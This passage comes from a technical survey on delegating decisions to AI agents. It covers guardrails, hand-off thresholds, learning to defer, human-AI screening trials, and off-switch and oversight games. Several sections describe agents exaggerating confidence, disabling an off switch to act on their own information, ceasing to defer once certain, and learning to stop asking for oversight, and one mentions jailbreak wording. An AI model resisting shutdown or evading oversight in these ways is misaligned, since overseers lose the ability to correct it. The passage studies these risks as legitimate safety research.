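McGovern and colleagues also consider an agent that makes several decisions for the same principal. A company might want to link these decisions, for example with a monthly budget that lets the agent spend more on one job if it spends less on another. Earlier research found that such links can help when the principal knows how the states are distributed. McGovern and colleagues prove that a principal who knows nothing about the distribution, including how the decisions are related, cannot do better than treating each decision separately. The proof assumes that losses add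 up across decisions and that preferences have a similar shape in each.

### Guardrails and honest instructions

So far the agent has had a reason to mislead the company. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) studies the reverse case, in which people may have a reason to mislead their own agent. A user describes to the agent what they want, the agent turns the description into an action, and a guardrail may change the action before it takes effect.

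An engineer at the coding company might need 50 servers. The agent passes on whatever number the engineer gives it, and a filter cuts every reservation to 80% of the request. If the engineer asks for 50, they get 40, so they would have to ask for 62.5 to get 50.

Dube proves that no guardrail can have all of these properties at once:

- It is *binding*: an honest description does not lead to the best action the user could originally have reached.
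- It is *truthful*: no other description would serve the user better than an honest one.
- It is *capability-preserving*: some description still leads to that best action.

The filter is binding and capability-preserving, so it cannot be truthful. The theorem assumes that the user has a single best reachable action, that the guardrail can remove reachable actions but not add new ones, and that any other users' agents behave as before.

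To prove this, suppose a guardrail is truthful and capability-preserving. The best original action is still reachable, and it is still the best because the guardrail added nothing. Truthfulness means that an honest description does as well as any other, so it must lead to an action as good for the user as the best one. Only one action is that good, so an honest description leads to it and the guardrail is not binding.

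The argument holds, and it depends on the first two assumptions. If two actions tied for best, a guardrail could switch the user from one to the other and have all three properties. It could also have all three if it could switch the user to a new, better action while leaving the original best action available.

However, the theorem depends heavily on its definition of "binding". As Dube acknowledges, a guardrail that changes nothing still counts as binding if the agent was already falling short of the best action. The theorem then amounts to the claim that if an honest description doesn't get the best result and another description does, the other description is better. This is nearly true by definition, like the impossibility result of Lovén and colleagues. The theorem is still useful to a designer who hopes that trimming requests will limit an agent without changing how people talk to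 it.

A second result quantifies the conflict. The loss from missing the best action is at most the value that a guardrail removes from the user's reach plus the user's gain from misdescribing the task. In the server example, that loss is (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01. With the filter, the engineer can recover all of it by exaggerating, but with a hard cap of 40 servers, the engineer cannot recover any of it.

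If a loyal agent knows which actions are allowed and picks the best of them, honest instructions remain the user's best choice. If a filter alters the agent's action afterwards, they may not be. This is a reason to give the agent a feasibility map it can consult, rather than a filter that silently corrects it. Dube connects the theorem to jailbreaking, in which users look for wording that gets round a model's safety training. But a developer who wants to prevent a harmful action has no wish to keep it available, and can avoid the conflict by making it truly unreachable.

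Dube tested the idea in July 2026 on 25 language models from five providers. Each model bid in an auction on a client's behalf, against a rival whose bid was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 300. A client who values the item at 200 should bid 100, for an expected gain of 33.3. Dube added a soft cap, hidden from the models, that reduced the part of any bid above 40 to 40% of its size. This turned the bid of 100 into 64 and lowered the expected gain to 29.0. The client could recover almost all of the loss by claiming a value of 375.

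With every model, users could have gained by misstating their value. This mostly follows from the cap, because seventeen of the models bid half the stated value up to that limit, and any bidder that does so gives the same result. Dube supplied the whole range of descriptions, so no user in the experiment chose to exaggerate. The cap was also not part of any model's own safety training.

A smaller comparison of five models has more practical interest. When Dube told them the formula for the cap and asked them to allow for it, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so almost perfectly. The other three overcorrected and did worse than they had with the hidden cap. When the models instead chose from a list of four permitted bids, four of them picked the best one and GPT-4o bid too high. Listing the permitted bids therefore worked better for these models than explaining how the cap would change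 their bids, although the list also made the task easier because it included the best bid and the models didn't have to calculate anything.

### Any problem, or a known class of problems

A company that grants an agent authority over one kind of decision takes a much smaller risk than one that grants it authority over everything. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) formalize this difference in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. In their model, a principal who is unsure about both the agent's beliefs and its values chooses between letting the agent decide and deciding alone.

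Herrmann and colleagues prove that for a principal to want to delegate every possible decision to an agent, the two must agree almost completely. If the principal would strictly prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer the same action.

The proof constructs a decision from a single disagreement, in which an agent with a particular set of beliefs and values would choose *b* but the principal would prefer *a*. The decision has two options with identical results unless the agent has exactly those beliefs and values, in which case one leads to *a* and the other to *b*. The agent picks *b* whenever the choice matters, so the principal would rather have decided alone. The construction works only if such options are available and the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues state both as assumptions,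 along with some technical ones about ties and the principal's preferences.

Under a feasibility map, the agent cannot make most of these tailor-made decisions. In another example, the principal thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows yet. The agent shares the principal's values but is badly underconfident. It puts the chance of rain at 0.6 when rain is certain and at 0.4 when rain is impossible.

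At any price between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent buys exactly when it will rain. At other prices, it does what the principal would have done anyway. The principal can therefore safely leave this bet to the agent, even though the two would disagree if the agent shared its estimate. For example, at a price of 0.9, a principal who heard the agent say 0.6 would know that rain was certain and buy, while the agent would refuse. The same agent would fail the approval gate's calibration requirement on every task.

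Limiting the class of decisions does not by itself make delegation worthwhile. In another example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Before choosing whether to open it, Bob learns one value that the box does not contain, but his payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability. Alice would average 2.33 by delegating to Bob if he shared her payoffs, but with his actual payoffs she averages only 1.92. She should choose for herself, because she averages 2 by always opening the box. Bob's information raises her average by 0.33, and his different payoffs lower it by 0.42.

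To make this comparison, a principal needs to estimate the agent's accuracy and bias in that kind of work. Herrmann and colleagues add the agent's reach, because an agent may take on decisions that the principal never faces, some of them much better and some much worse. A coding agent with access to the production database can do more good and more harm than one with equally good judgement but no access. By leaving database changes out of the map, the company limits the agent's reach without having to improve its judgement.

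The company could also learn by sometimes letting the agent decide and sometimes not, and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a standard algorithm for this kind of trial and error and found that it settled on the right choice if the payoffs did not vary too widely. They warn that the method becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, because the company bears the consequences of the failures it learns from.

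## Classifiers that defer to people

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, for instance mammograms into "normal" and "suspicious". Engineers studied classifiers that could decline a case decades before anyone worried about an AI agent exaggerating its confidence. The designer sets the rule for declining, software applies it, and a person takes the declined cases. Nobody rewards the classifier for getting permission to decide, so this research can mostly ignore incentives. It studies where the threshold should lie and how well the delegate does on the cases it receives, both of which the committed policy takes as given.

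### A threshold derived from costs

The engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957). Such a machine could name a character or reject it and leave it to a person. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d. If the machine's best guess is right with probability p, guessing costs 1 − p on average. The machine should therefore guess whenever 1 − p is no more than d, or

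p ≥ 1 − d

The coding company's threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a hand-off cost of 0.2. Lovén and Tarkoma's break-even point gives the same threshold if a success is worth 0, a failure −1 and a hand-off −d. In the earlier example, the 0.2 was the sum of the engineers' 5% failure rate and 0.15 per task for their time. A manager who disputes the threshold can argue about those two numbers, which is easier than debating how confident an agent should be.

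With two categories, a classifier that follows Chow's rule never hands off a case once the hand-off penalty d reaches 0.5, because the likelier category is right at least half the time. The coding agent's p has no such floor because it is the chance that an action succeeds, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

Lovén and colleagues take the abstain action in their original model from this tradition, but in Chow's system a person still reads any character the machine rejects.

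### Coverage and error on the cases kept

Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself. The selective error is its error rate on those cases alone. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and the curve that relates them is the risk-coverage curve, a term from Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). If the coding agent takes on its kinds of task in order of confidence, the curve has five points:

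| Tasks the agent keeps | Coverage | Failures among kept tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting edits | 40% | 2.0% |
| Also test fixes | 65% | 5.1% |
| Also dependency upgrades | 80% | 6.9% |
| Also refactoring | 92% | 10.6% |
| Everything | 100% | 13.4% |

A company can use the curve without putting a price on anything. If it will tolerate failures in 7% of the work the agent does itself, it can let the agent keep the first three kinds of task and get 80% coverage.

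Chow returned to this trade-off in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). A case at the threshold fails with probability d, so rejecting a few more such cases removes errors at the rate d. Someone who knows how many cases the classifier would reject at every threshold can therefore calculate its error rate without checking any answers. For the coding agent, upgrades make up 15% of tasks and fail with probability 0.15, so rejecting them removes failures on 2.25% of all tasks. The calculation relies on accurate probabilities, so inflated reports of confidence would make the result too optimistic.

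Under a yes-or-no gate, coverage equals the autonomy measure A if the agent carries out exactly the tasks the gate approves. But a classifier cannot choose its cases, whereas the coding agent may tidy one module instead of refactoring several. At 92% coverage, that substitution would cut the failure rate on kept tasks from 10.6% to 7.3% without making the agent better at refactoring.

Selective error also differs from the calibration score C. If the agent halved every confidence report, formatting edits would still rank first and database changes last, so a company that also halved its threshold would get the same five points on the curve. The Brier loss, however, would rise by about 0.19 per task. Conversely, an agent that reports 0.55 for every database change is perfectly calibrated on them and still fails at 45%. The curve depends on how the reports rank tasks, whereas Chow's rule compares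 each report with 1 − d and so works only if the reports are accurate. With halved reports and a threshold of 0.8, the agent would keep no tasks.

### Comparing the agent with its delegate

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty d to every rejected case, as if the person were equally good at all of them. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), which introduced learning to defer. They train the model on the loss of the whole system, which is the model's own error on cases it keeps and the person's error plus an adjustable penalty on cases it passes on. If the person errs equally often on every case, this amounts to Chow's rule. If the person's error rate varies, the model can learn to keep a hard case that the person would be even more likely to get wrong. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers,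 so their results don't show how real people would perform.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag worked out a training method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) that arrives at the best rule, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model. The best rule, when a hand-off has no cost of its own, is to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess. To learn it, the classifier gets one extra label, "defer". Each training case comes with the correct answer y and the answer m that the expert gave, and the loss is

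−log g(y) − 1[m = y] · log g(defer)

Here g is the weight the classifier puts on each label, with the weights adding up to 1, and 1[m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. Putting weight on the correct answer lowers the loss, and so does putting weight on "defer" when the expert was right. Suppose the classifier can't tell a group of cases apart, and there are two possible answers. The likelier answer is right 65% of the time and the expert is right 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the weights on the likelier answer, the other answer and "defer" are in the ratio 0.65 to 0.35 to 0.60. The likelier answer has the largest weight, so the classifier keeps these cases. If the expert were right 70% of the time, "defer" would have the largest weight and the cases would go to the expert.

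The same comparison changes what the coding company should do. So far its engineers have been equally good at everything. Suppose instead that they succeed on 88% of dependency upgrades, 60% of refactorings and 90% of database changes:

| Tasks handed to engineers | Autonomy | Success across all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.65% |
| Database changes | 92% | 89.45% |
| Database changes and refactoring | 80% | 88.85% |
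| Database changes and upgrades | 77% | 89.90% |
| All three | 65% | 89.30% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the feasibility map from the earlier example hands off all three kinds of job. Handing off only database changes gives a slightly higher success rate and leaves the agent 27 percentage points more of the work. Most of the harm from the broader policy comes from handing off refactoring. The agent's chance of success there is 0.65, which is below the threshold, so the job goes to an engineer who does worse. Theorem 35 excludes this case because it assumes a competent delegate.

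Handing off both upgrades and database changes gives the highest success rate, but an engineer adds only 0.03 to the chance that an upgrade works. That isn't worth it if the engineer's time costs 0.15 per task. Chow's rule still applies if the company calculates d for each kind of task as the engineer's failure rate plus the cost of time. The threshold is then the engineer's success rate minus 0.15, which is 0.73 for upgrades, 0.45 for refactoring and 0.75 for database changes. The agent's success rate is below the threshold only for database changes.

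### People on the cases software finds uncertain

Learning to defer treats the person's success rate as fixed for each case, but it may depend on what the software tells them. *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the abstract of an experimental study of radiologists by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz. The radiologists gave the software's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement and ignored the overlap between the two. The researchers concluded that, unless someone could correct these mistakes, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the software, and rarely to a radiologist with the software's help.

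Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a similar division of labour on fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants recruited online judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and earned more for accurate answers. The software was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers adjusted its probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements it gave a 0.7 probability of being true were true.

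In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the software's probability on the screen. Where it showed 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the software. Where it showed less than 0.33 or more than 0.69, they would have done better by simply following it. The researchers used those two figures as the boundaries of a policy in which the software decides the confident cases and people decide the rest. In September, 2,000 other participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Four of the results bear on handing off, and the table adds the calculated accuracy of the software alone:

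| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who see the software's probability | 72.3% |
| Software alone | 73.3% |
| Software decides confident cases, people the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| Software decides confident cases, people the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the software beat leaving everything to the software by 1.6 percentage points. Under the best policy, the software judged about 55% of the statements (its coverage) and people judged the rest. Showing people the software's probability on the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain.

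The software did not decide anything. Participants never saw the statements it would have handled, and the researchers calculated its accuracy on them from the adjusted probabilities. This is reasonable for these statements because the researchers had fitted the probabilities to the database's own labels, but it does not show how a live system would perform once the mix of statements changed.

The statements that the software was uncertain about were also harder than average for people. Without help, participants were right on about 64% of the statements that the software rated between 0.40 and 0.68, compared with 68.9% overall. Similarly, if an agent and a company's engineers struggled with the same tasks, the engineers' average record would overstate how well they do on the work the agent refers to them.

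Confident predictions also made people work less, with participants spending about 40% less time on a statement rated at 1 than on one rated at 0.5. However, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that most of the lost accuracy came from people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Correcting that overconfidence would have added 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, while correcting their underuse of the software's probability would have added only 0.1. The radiologists had shown the opposite pattern, and the researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Software engineers reviewing an agent's work may not resemble either group.

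People add less accuracy when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026. With web search, the model alone was 86.4% accurate. The best division of labour referred 13.9% of statements to people and raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Letting people make every decision after seeing the model's probability would have lowered accuracy to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond as they did in 2024. The gain is also small compared with the errors in the answer key. When the researchers examined 20 of the model's supposed mistakes, they judged that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label.

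### Screening mammograms

Breast screening has more at stake and uses trained professionals. In an earlier study on stored mammograms, software cleared the exams that appeared normal and helped radiologists with the rest. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, this combination found 89.8% of cancers, compared with 84.6% for the software alone and 87.2% for the average radiologist. It also correctly cleared more healthy women than either.

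Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement in a prospective trial in Córdoba, Spain. Between March 2022 and January 2024 they enrolled 31,301 women and applied two strategies to their mammograms in parallel. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam independently. Under the other, exams that the software classified as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support.

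The trial's abstract (reproduced by Institut national du cancer, 2026) reports that the software strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. The recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, rose by a relative 14.8%, and the trial failed to show that it was no worse than under standard reading. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* gives the recall rates as 4.8% under standard reading and 5.5% under the software strategy. For every 1,000 women screened, the software strategy found about one more cancer and called back about seven more women than standard reading did.

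Here too, people read even the exams that the software cleared, whereas in a real deployment the software's decision would be final. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, from the software's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, confirms that every exam also went through standard double reading. The trial therefore measured what an autonomous first step would have done.

A cleared exam can't lead to a detection, so the extra cancers must have come from exams that radiologists read with the software's support. The rise in detection therefore isn't evidence that clearing exams finds cancers either. The trial tested that support and the hand-off rule together. Detection and recall rose in conventional digital mammography but stayed stable in tomosynthesis, which images the breast in layers.

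A Swedish randomised trial gave software less authority. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the trial involved 105,934 women and that software scored the mammograms of about half of them from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In this group, cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were 12% less common than under standard screening. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the reduction in workload at 44.3%.

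A person read every exam in that trial, so the software's coverage was zero. The autonomy measure would not include any of the human time saved, because it counts who makes each decision and not how much human time the decision takes. A software company could do the same by assigning one reviewer to an agent's routine changes and two to its riskier ones.

### Outcomes nobody observes

To compare its agent with its engineers, the coding company needs both success rates for each kind of task, but ordinary records don't contain both. If the agent does all the upgrades, the company never sees the engineers' success rate of 0.88, just as it gets no evidence about the agent on work it excludes from the map. Mozannar and Sontag's training method has the same problem because it needs cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer.

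Records can mislead even when both parties do the same kind of task. Return to the two sorts of upgrade, with routine ones making up 10% of all tasks and troublesome ones 5%. Suppose the agent hands off only the troublesome ones:

| Upgrade | Agent's chance | Engineers' chance | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.92 | agent |
| Troublesome | 0.65 | 0.80 | engineers |

In the records, the agent succeeded on 95% of its upgrades and the engineers on 80% of theirs. The engineers' rate was lower because their upgrades were harder, not because they were less skilled. A manager who compared only these rates might give every upgrade to the agent, and success on upgrades would then fall from 90% to 85%.

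To make a fair comparison, the company has to keep an upgrade's difficulty from determining who does it. It can run trials of randomly chosen handed-off upgrades on a copy of the software, and it can send a random sample of the agent's routine upgrades to engineers. The Córdoba trial avoided the problem by applying both strategies to every exam, so it saved no human reading during the trial. A cancer that both strategies missed would still be found only later, if at all. The Swedish trial addresses this gap by counting cancers found between screening rounds.

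### Corrections that hide a worsening agent

Human review makes an agent's output better and its record harder to interpret. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this effect masking. Let s be the agent's success rate before review and c the share of its errors that reviewers catch and fix. The success rate after review is

s + (1 − s)c

In Azevedo's example, s is 0.667 and c is 0.70, so the corrected rate is 0.90. A principal who granted authority based on the corrected rate would overrate the agent by 35%.

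That example exaggerates the effect because the 0.667 is an evidence score, which Azevedo lets decay towards zero as records age, rather than a plain success rate. The agent's underlying skill in the example is 0.80. With the same reviewers, its corrected rate would be 0.94, which overstates that skill by 17.5%.

More worryingly, review can hide trends. If c stays at 0.70, only 30% of any change in the agent shows up after review, so a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 before review appears as a drop from 0.94 to 0.91. If the reviewers also became more careful and caught 80% of errors, the corrected rate would stay at 0.94 and the decline would not show at all. The catch rate may also fall, for instance from approval fatigue, and the output can then get worse even though the agent has not changed.

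The same arithmetic limits how much work can go unreviewed. If reviewers check a share k of the output, the success rate after review is s + (1 − s)ck. With s at 0.55, c at 0.65 and a target of 0.80, Azevedo calculates that they must check at least 85% of the output. An agent with that success rate therefore saves reviewers little effort, even if the reviewed work meets the target.

Azevedo's remedy is to record outcomes before and after correction separately and to grant authority based only on the outcomes before correction. This requires either someone to assess a sample of the agent's work before any correction, or a parallel run whose output nobody uses. In Azevedo's simulations, relying on the corrected rate granted 36% too much authority. However, the simulated agents and reviewers follow the model's own equations, so the simulations show how large the error could be under those assumptions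 but provide little evidence of how often it occurs in real companies.

Handing off tasks can also hide a decline in the agent's performance. Suppose the coding company hands off only database changes, for an overall success rate of 89.45%, and the agent's chance of success on upgrades then falls from 0.85 to 0.70. This is below the upgrade threshold of 0.73, so an honest agent starts handing upgrades off. The engineers succeed on 88% of them, which raises the company's overall success rate to 89.9% even though the agent has become worse. With the engineers' time counted at 0.15 per hand-off, however, net value falls from 0.8825 to 0.8645 per task. A manager who also tracked coverage would see it drop from 92% to 77% and have a reason to investigate.

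## Games in which the agent chooses whether to defer

Falling coverage reveals that an agent is getting worse, but only if the agent follows its hand-off rule. An agent not bound by a rule will defer only when deferring serves its own objective. Two game models describe when it does. In both, deferring means letting a person stop or change the agent's plan, which the agent otherwise carries out.

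### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent with a plan and three options. The agent can carry out the plan without waiting for the human, announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off, or switch itself off. The plan is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Only the human knows U, but the agent's objective is to get the human as much value as possible.

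Suppose the agent believes that the plan is worth +1 with a chance of 0.7 and −1 with a chance of 0.3.

- If it acts at once, it expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- If it switches itself off, it gets 0.
- If it defers, a rational human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The agent expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Deferring beats acting by 0.3, the expected loss that the veto prevents. It beats switching off by 0.7, the expected benefit that the human allows. Neither amount can be negative, whatever the agent believes, so deferring to a rational human never lowers the agent's expected payoff. Both amounts are positive whenever the agent thinks the plan could turn out well or badly.

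Waiting benefits the agent only if the veto depends on the plan's value. If lightning disabled the waiting agent half the time, whatever the plan's value, waiting would be worth 0.2, and the agent would do better to act at once.

People also make mistakes. If the human wrongly stops good plans and wrongly allows bad ones at the same rate ε, deferring yields

0.7(1 − ε) − 0.3ε = 0.7 − ε

The agent therefore prefers to act once ε exceeds 0.3. More generally, an agent that thinks its plan is probably good defers only if the human's error rate is below the agent's own chance of being wrong. Learning to defer uses a similar comparison, but here the agent makes it, using its own estimates of both numbers.

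Suppose a success by the coding agent is worth 1 and a failure −1, and an engineer is wrong 12% of the time about whether an individual change will work. The agent would act alone on formatting edits and test fixes, which are 65% of its work, and ask about everything else. If it estimated the engineer's error rate at 20%, it would also make dependency upgrades alone, raising the share of work it does without asking to 80%, although nobody at the company set either boundary.

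Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a subtler model of human error, in which mistakes are common when little is at stake but rare when much is. They still find cases where the agent should not defer, such as a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

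*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three other simplifying assumptions of the model: the game lasts one round, the human is rational, and giving feedback takes no time or effort. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a framework in which an agent learns what a person wants partly from what the person does. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it. Over several rounds, an agent that allows a shutdown also gives up whatever it could have learned or done later. In the example, if each request uses 0.1 of the human's time, the agent asks only when ε is below 0.2.

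The result also requires that the agent have no objective other than the human's. Suppose training gave it an extra reward of 0.5 for every plan it carried out, similar to the approval reward in the earlier sections. It would then defer only if ε were below 0.125.

A developer cannot fix all this by making the agent doubt itself more, because too much doubt makes it defer when acting would be better. If a plan has a 0.98 chance of being good but the agent believes the chance is 0.7, it will defer to the engineer with the 12% error rate. Its average payoff will then be 0.86, compared with 0.96 if it had acted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the loss from excessive doubt grew with the number of actions the agent could choose from.

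### When the agent becomes certain

The agent's incentive to defer shrinks as it learns. An agent that is 99% sure of its plan has no reason to consult anyone who errs more than 1% of the time, and one that is completely sure defers only to a human who never errs. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) traces the objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it against the research group of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

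The problem can arise before the agent is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that an agent with another source might disable its switch, gather information and then decide. In the example, an agent that could find out for itself whether the plan was good, with a 5% error rate, would expect 0.65 from doing so. It would then defer only to a human who erred less than 5% of the time, whereas without that option it would defer to one who erred less than 30% of the time.

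Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has really learned what people want does no harm by ignoring a mistaken shutdown. If the agent is certain and wrong, either its starting beliefs excluded the truth or it misread the evidence. Both are faults in how the agent was built, and *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* notes that any method can fail if its builders implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others.

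This reply works for an ideal agent, but people want an off switch mainly for agents that have turned out badly. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. The AI has a reason to ask people about the colour, but no reason to ask whether they want the paperclips.

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) starts from the requirement that people should be able to redirect a system even when its code contains errors. MIRI, summarizing Carey's argument in *New paper*, prefers a guarantee that requires only one small verified module to be correct, rather than the agent's entire set of prior beliefs. Software that checks each action against a feasibility map is such a module, although it covers only what the map lists.

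Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference part of the agent's objective rather than deriving it from the agent's uncertainty. The objective has five separate parts and gives deference enough weight that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. A developer would still have to get a trained agent to adopt that ranking.

### Who knows more

In the off-switch game, the human knows the plan's value and the agent has to guess, whereas the coding company's agent knows more than the company does about whether a refactoring will work. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which each side sees only part of the situation. It proves that an agent which observes everything the human observes has no incentive to defer, even though they share a goal. The coding agent would therefore ask an engineer only if the engineer could see something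 it could not, such as a maintenance window that nobody had written down.

Giving the human more information can make the agent ask less often. Suppose an engineer reviews two kinds of change that she cannot tell apart. At first she sees only a test result, which helps her a little with both kinds, so the agent asks about both. Then she also receives a security report, which helps a lot with one kind and not at all with the other. She sensibly follows the security report whenever it disagrees with the test result. Her decisions on the other kind are now close to random, so the agent stops asking about it. The company gains overall, but someone who measured oversight by the number of requests would conclude that it had weakened.

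### The Oversight Game

The off-switch game assumes that the human always pays attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes attention a choice and lets the interaction run over many steps. It leaves a trained agent unchanged and adds only a layer that decides when to ask. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, an oversight process can keep the agent's action, replace it or shut the system down. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead.

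Under Overman and Bayati's rules, human oversight has no effect unless the agent asks for it, even though they describe human intervention as always an immediate possibility.

Their main result concerns Markov potential games. "Markov" means that play moves through a series of situations, and that the current situation and the players' choices determine the chances of what comes next. In a potential game, a single shared score tracks both players' incentives: if one player changes its behaviour and the other does not, its own gain or loss equals the change in the shared score. It follows that each player's value is the shared score plus a private term that only the other player's behaviour affects:

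agent's value = Φ + U_AI (which depends on the human's behaviour)

human's value = Φ + U_H (which depends on the agent's behaviour)

Here Φ is the shared score, not the feasibility map. The *ask-burden assumption* is that U_H never falls when the agent switches from asking to acting, which means the human gets no private benefit from being asked.

Now suppose the agent switches from asking to acting in one situation, and this does not lower its own value.

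1. The human's behaviour has not changed, so U_AI is the same as before.
2. The change in the agent's value is therefore exactly the change in Φ, which must be zero or positive.
3. The change in the human's value is that same change in Φ plus the change in U_H.
4. By the ask-burden assumption, the change in U_H is also zero or positive, so the human's value cannot fall.

For example, if the agent gains 2 by acting alone and spares the human an interruption worth 1, the human gains 3 in total. But if the human learns something worth 3 from each request, as a trainee reviewer might, acting alone lowers U_H by 3 and the human loses 1 overall.

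In a potential game, the theorem's assumption amounts to requiring that the human gain at least as much as the agent whenever the agent stops asking. It follows almost directly that a gain for the agent is not a loss for the human. The theorem is most useful as a test in which a designer can look for anything the agent gains by acting alone that the human does not.

The simplest way to pass the test is to give both players the same reward, which makes both private terms zero. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that penalizes unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. They also prove weaker guarantees for rewards that differ slightly. If private rewards are at most κ per step and the discount factor is γ, the human can lose no more than 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent gains by acting alone. In one of their experiments κ is 0.5, so the limit is 200 with the discount factor of 0.99 that they report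 for the environment. The penalty for an unsafe action in that experiment is 50, so the guarantee would allow a loss equal to the penalty for four unsafe actions.

### Two ways to settle down

Overman and Bayati illustrate the rewards with a user who is giving a party and tells an agent to grant smart-lock access to everyone invited by email. The user doesn't say which emails count. If the agent guesses, there is an 80% chance of a violation that costs 40, an expected loss of 32. Asking costs 3 and overseeing costs 3. Leaving aside what happens later in the task, both players receive:

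| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −32 | −35 |
| Agent asks | −35 | −6 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But it is also a Nash equilibrium for the agent to act and the human to trust, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own behaviour. Either would lose 3 for no benefit by switching alone.

In a potential game, players who each learn independently settle near some Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. The theorem does not help here either, because when the human always trusts, an agent that stops asking saves both players 3, as the theorem implies, but leaves them with the loss of 32. Overman and Bayati prove that if any safe behaviour exists, so does a safe equilibrium with the least possible oversight. They also prove that a large enough penalty makes the best joint behaviour safe, but neither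 result ensures that the players will learn to behave safely.

The outcome therefore depends on where the players start. In the table, the agent benefits from asking when the human oversees more than about 9% of the time. If the human oversees frequently at the start, the players should reach the good outcome, but a company whose staff have stopped looking at requests may train its agent to stop making them.

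### The gridworld and tool-use experiments

The first experiment used a simulated map of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along efficient corridors, then put lava in three places on its route. The unchanged agent would have walked through all three. They added the oversight layer and trained both players for 5,000 rounds, with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The overseer could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, so a correction was a random safe move.

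Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds. At first, the agent asked about half the time and the human oversaw about half the time. Both rates fell to 28.2%, so the agent acted alone on roughly 72% of steps. Violations also reached zero when only the agent was penalized for asking (by 0.05) and only the human for overseeing (by 0.5). In that case, the agent asked on about 40% of steps and the human oversaw about 32%.

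Each round used 32 attempts, so the players had up to 80,000 attempts to discover the lava. That much trial and error is harmless in a simulation, but a coding agent could not learn about production databases that way.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, turned each scenario into a short sequence of situations, typically with two or three risky ones. Two fine-tuned copies of another language model, Qwen3-30B, played the agent and the human. Each learned separately from the shared reward on 114 scenarios, and the other 30 were used for testing.

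| Average over ten runs | Risky situations | Safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Human" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

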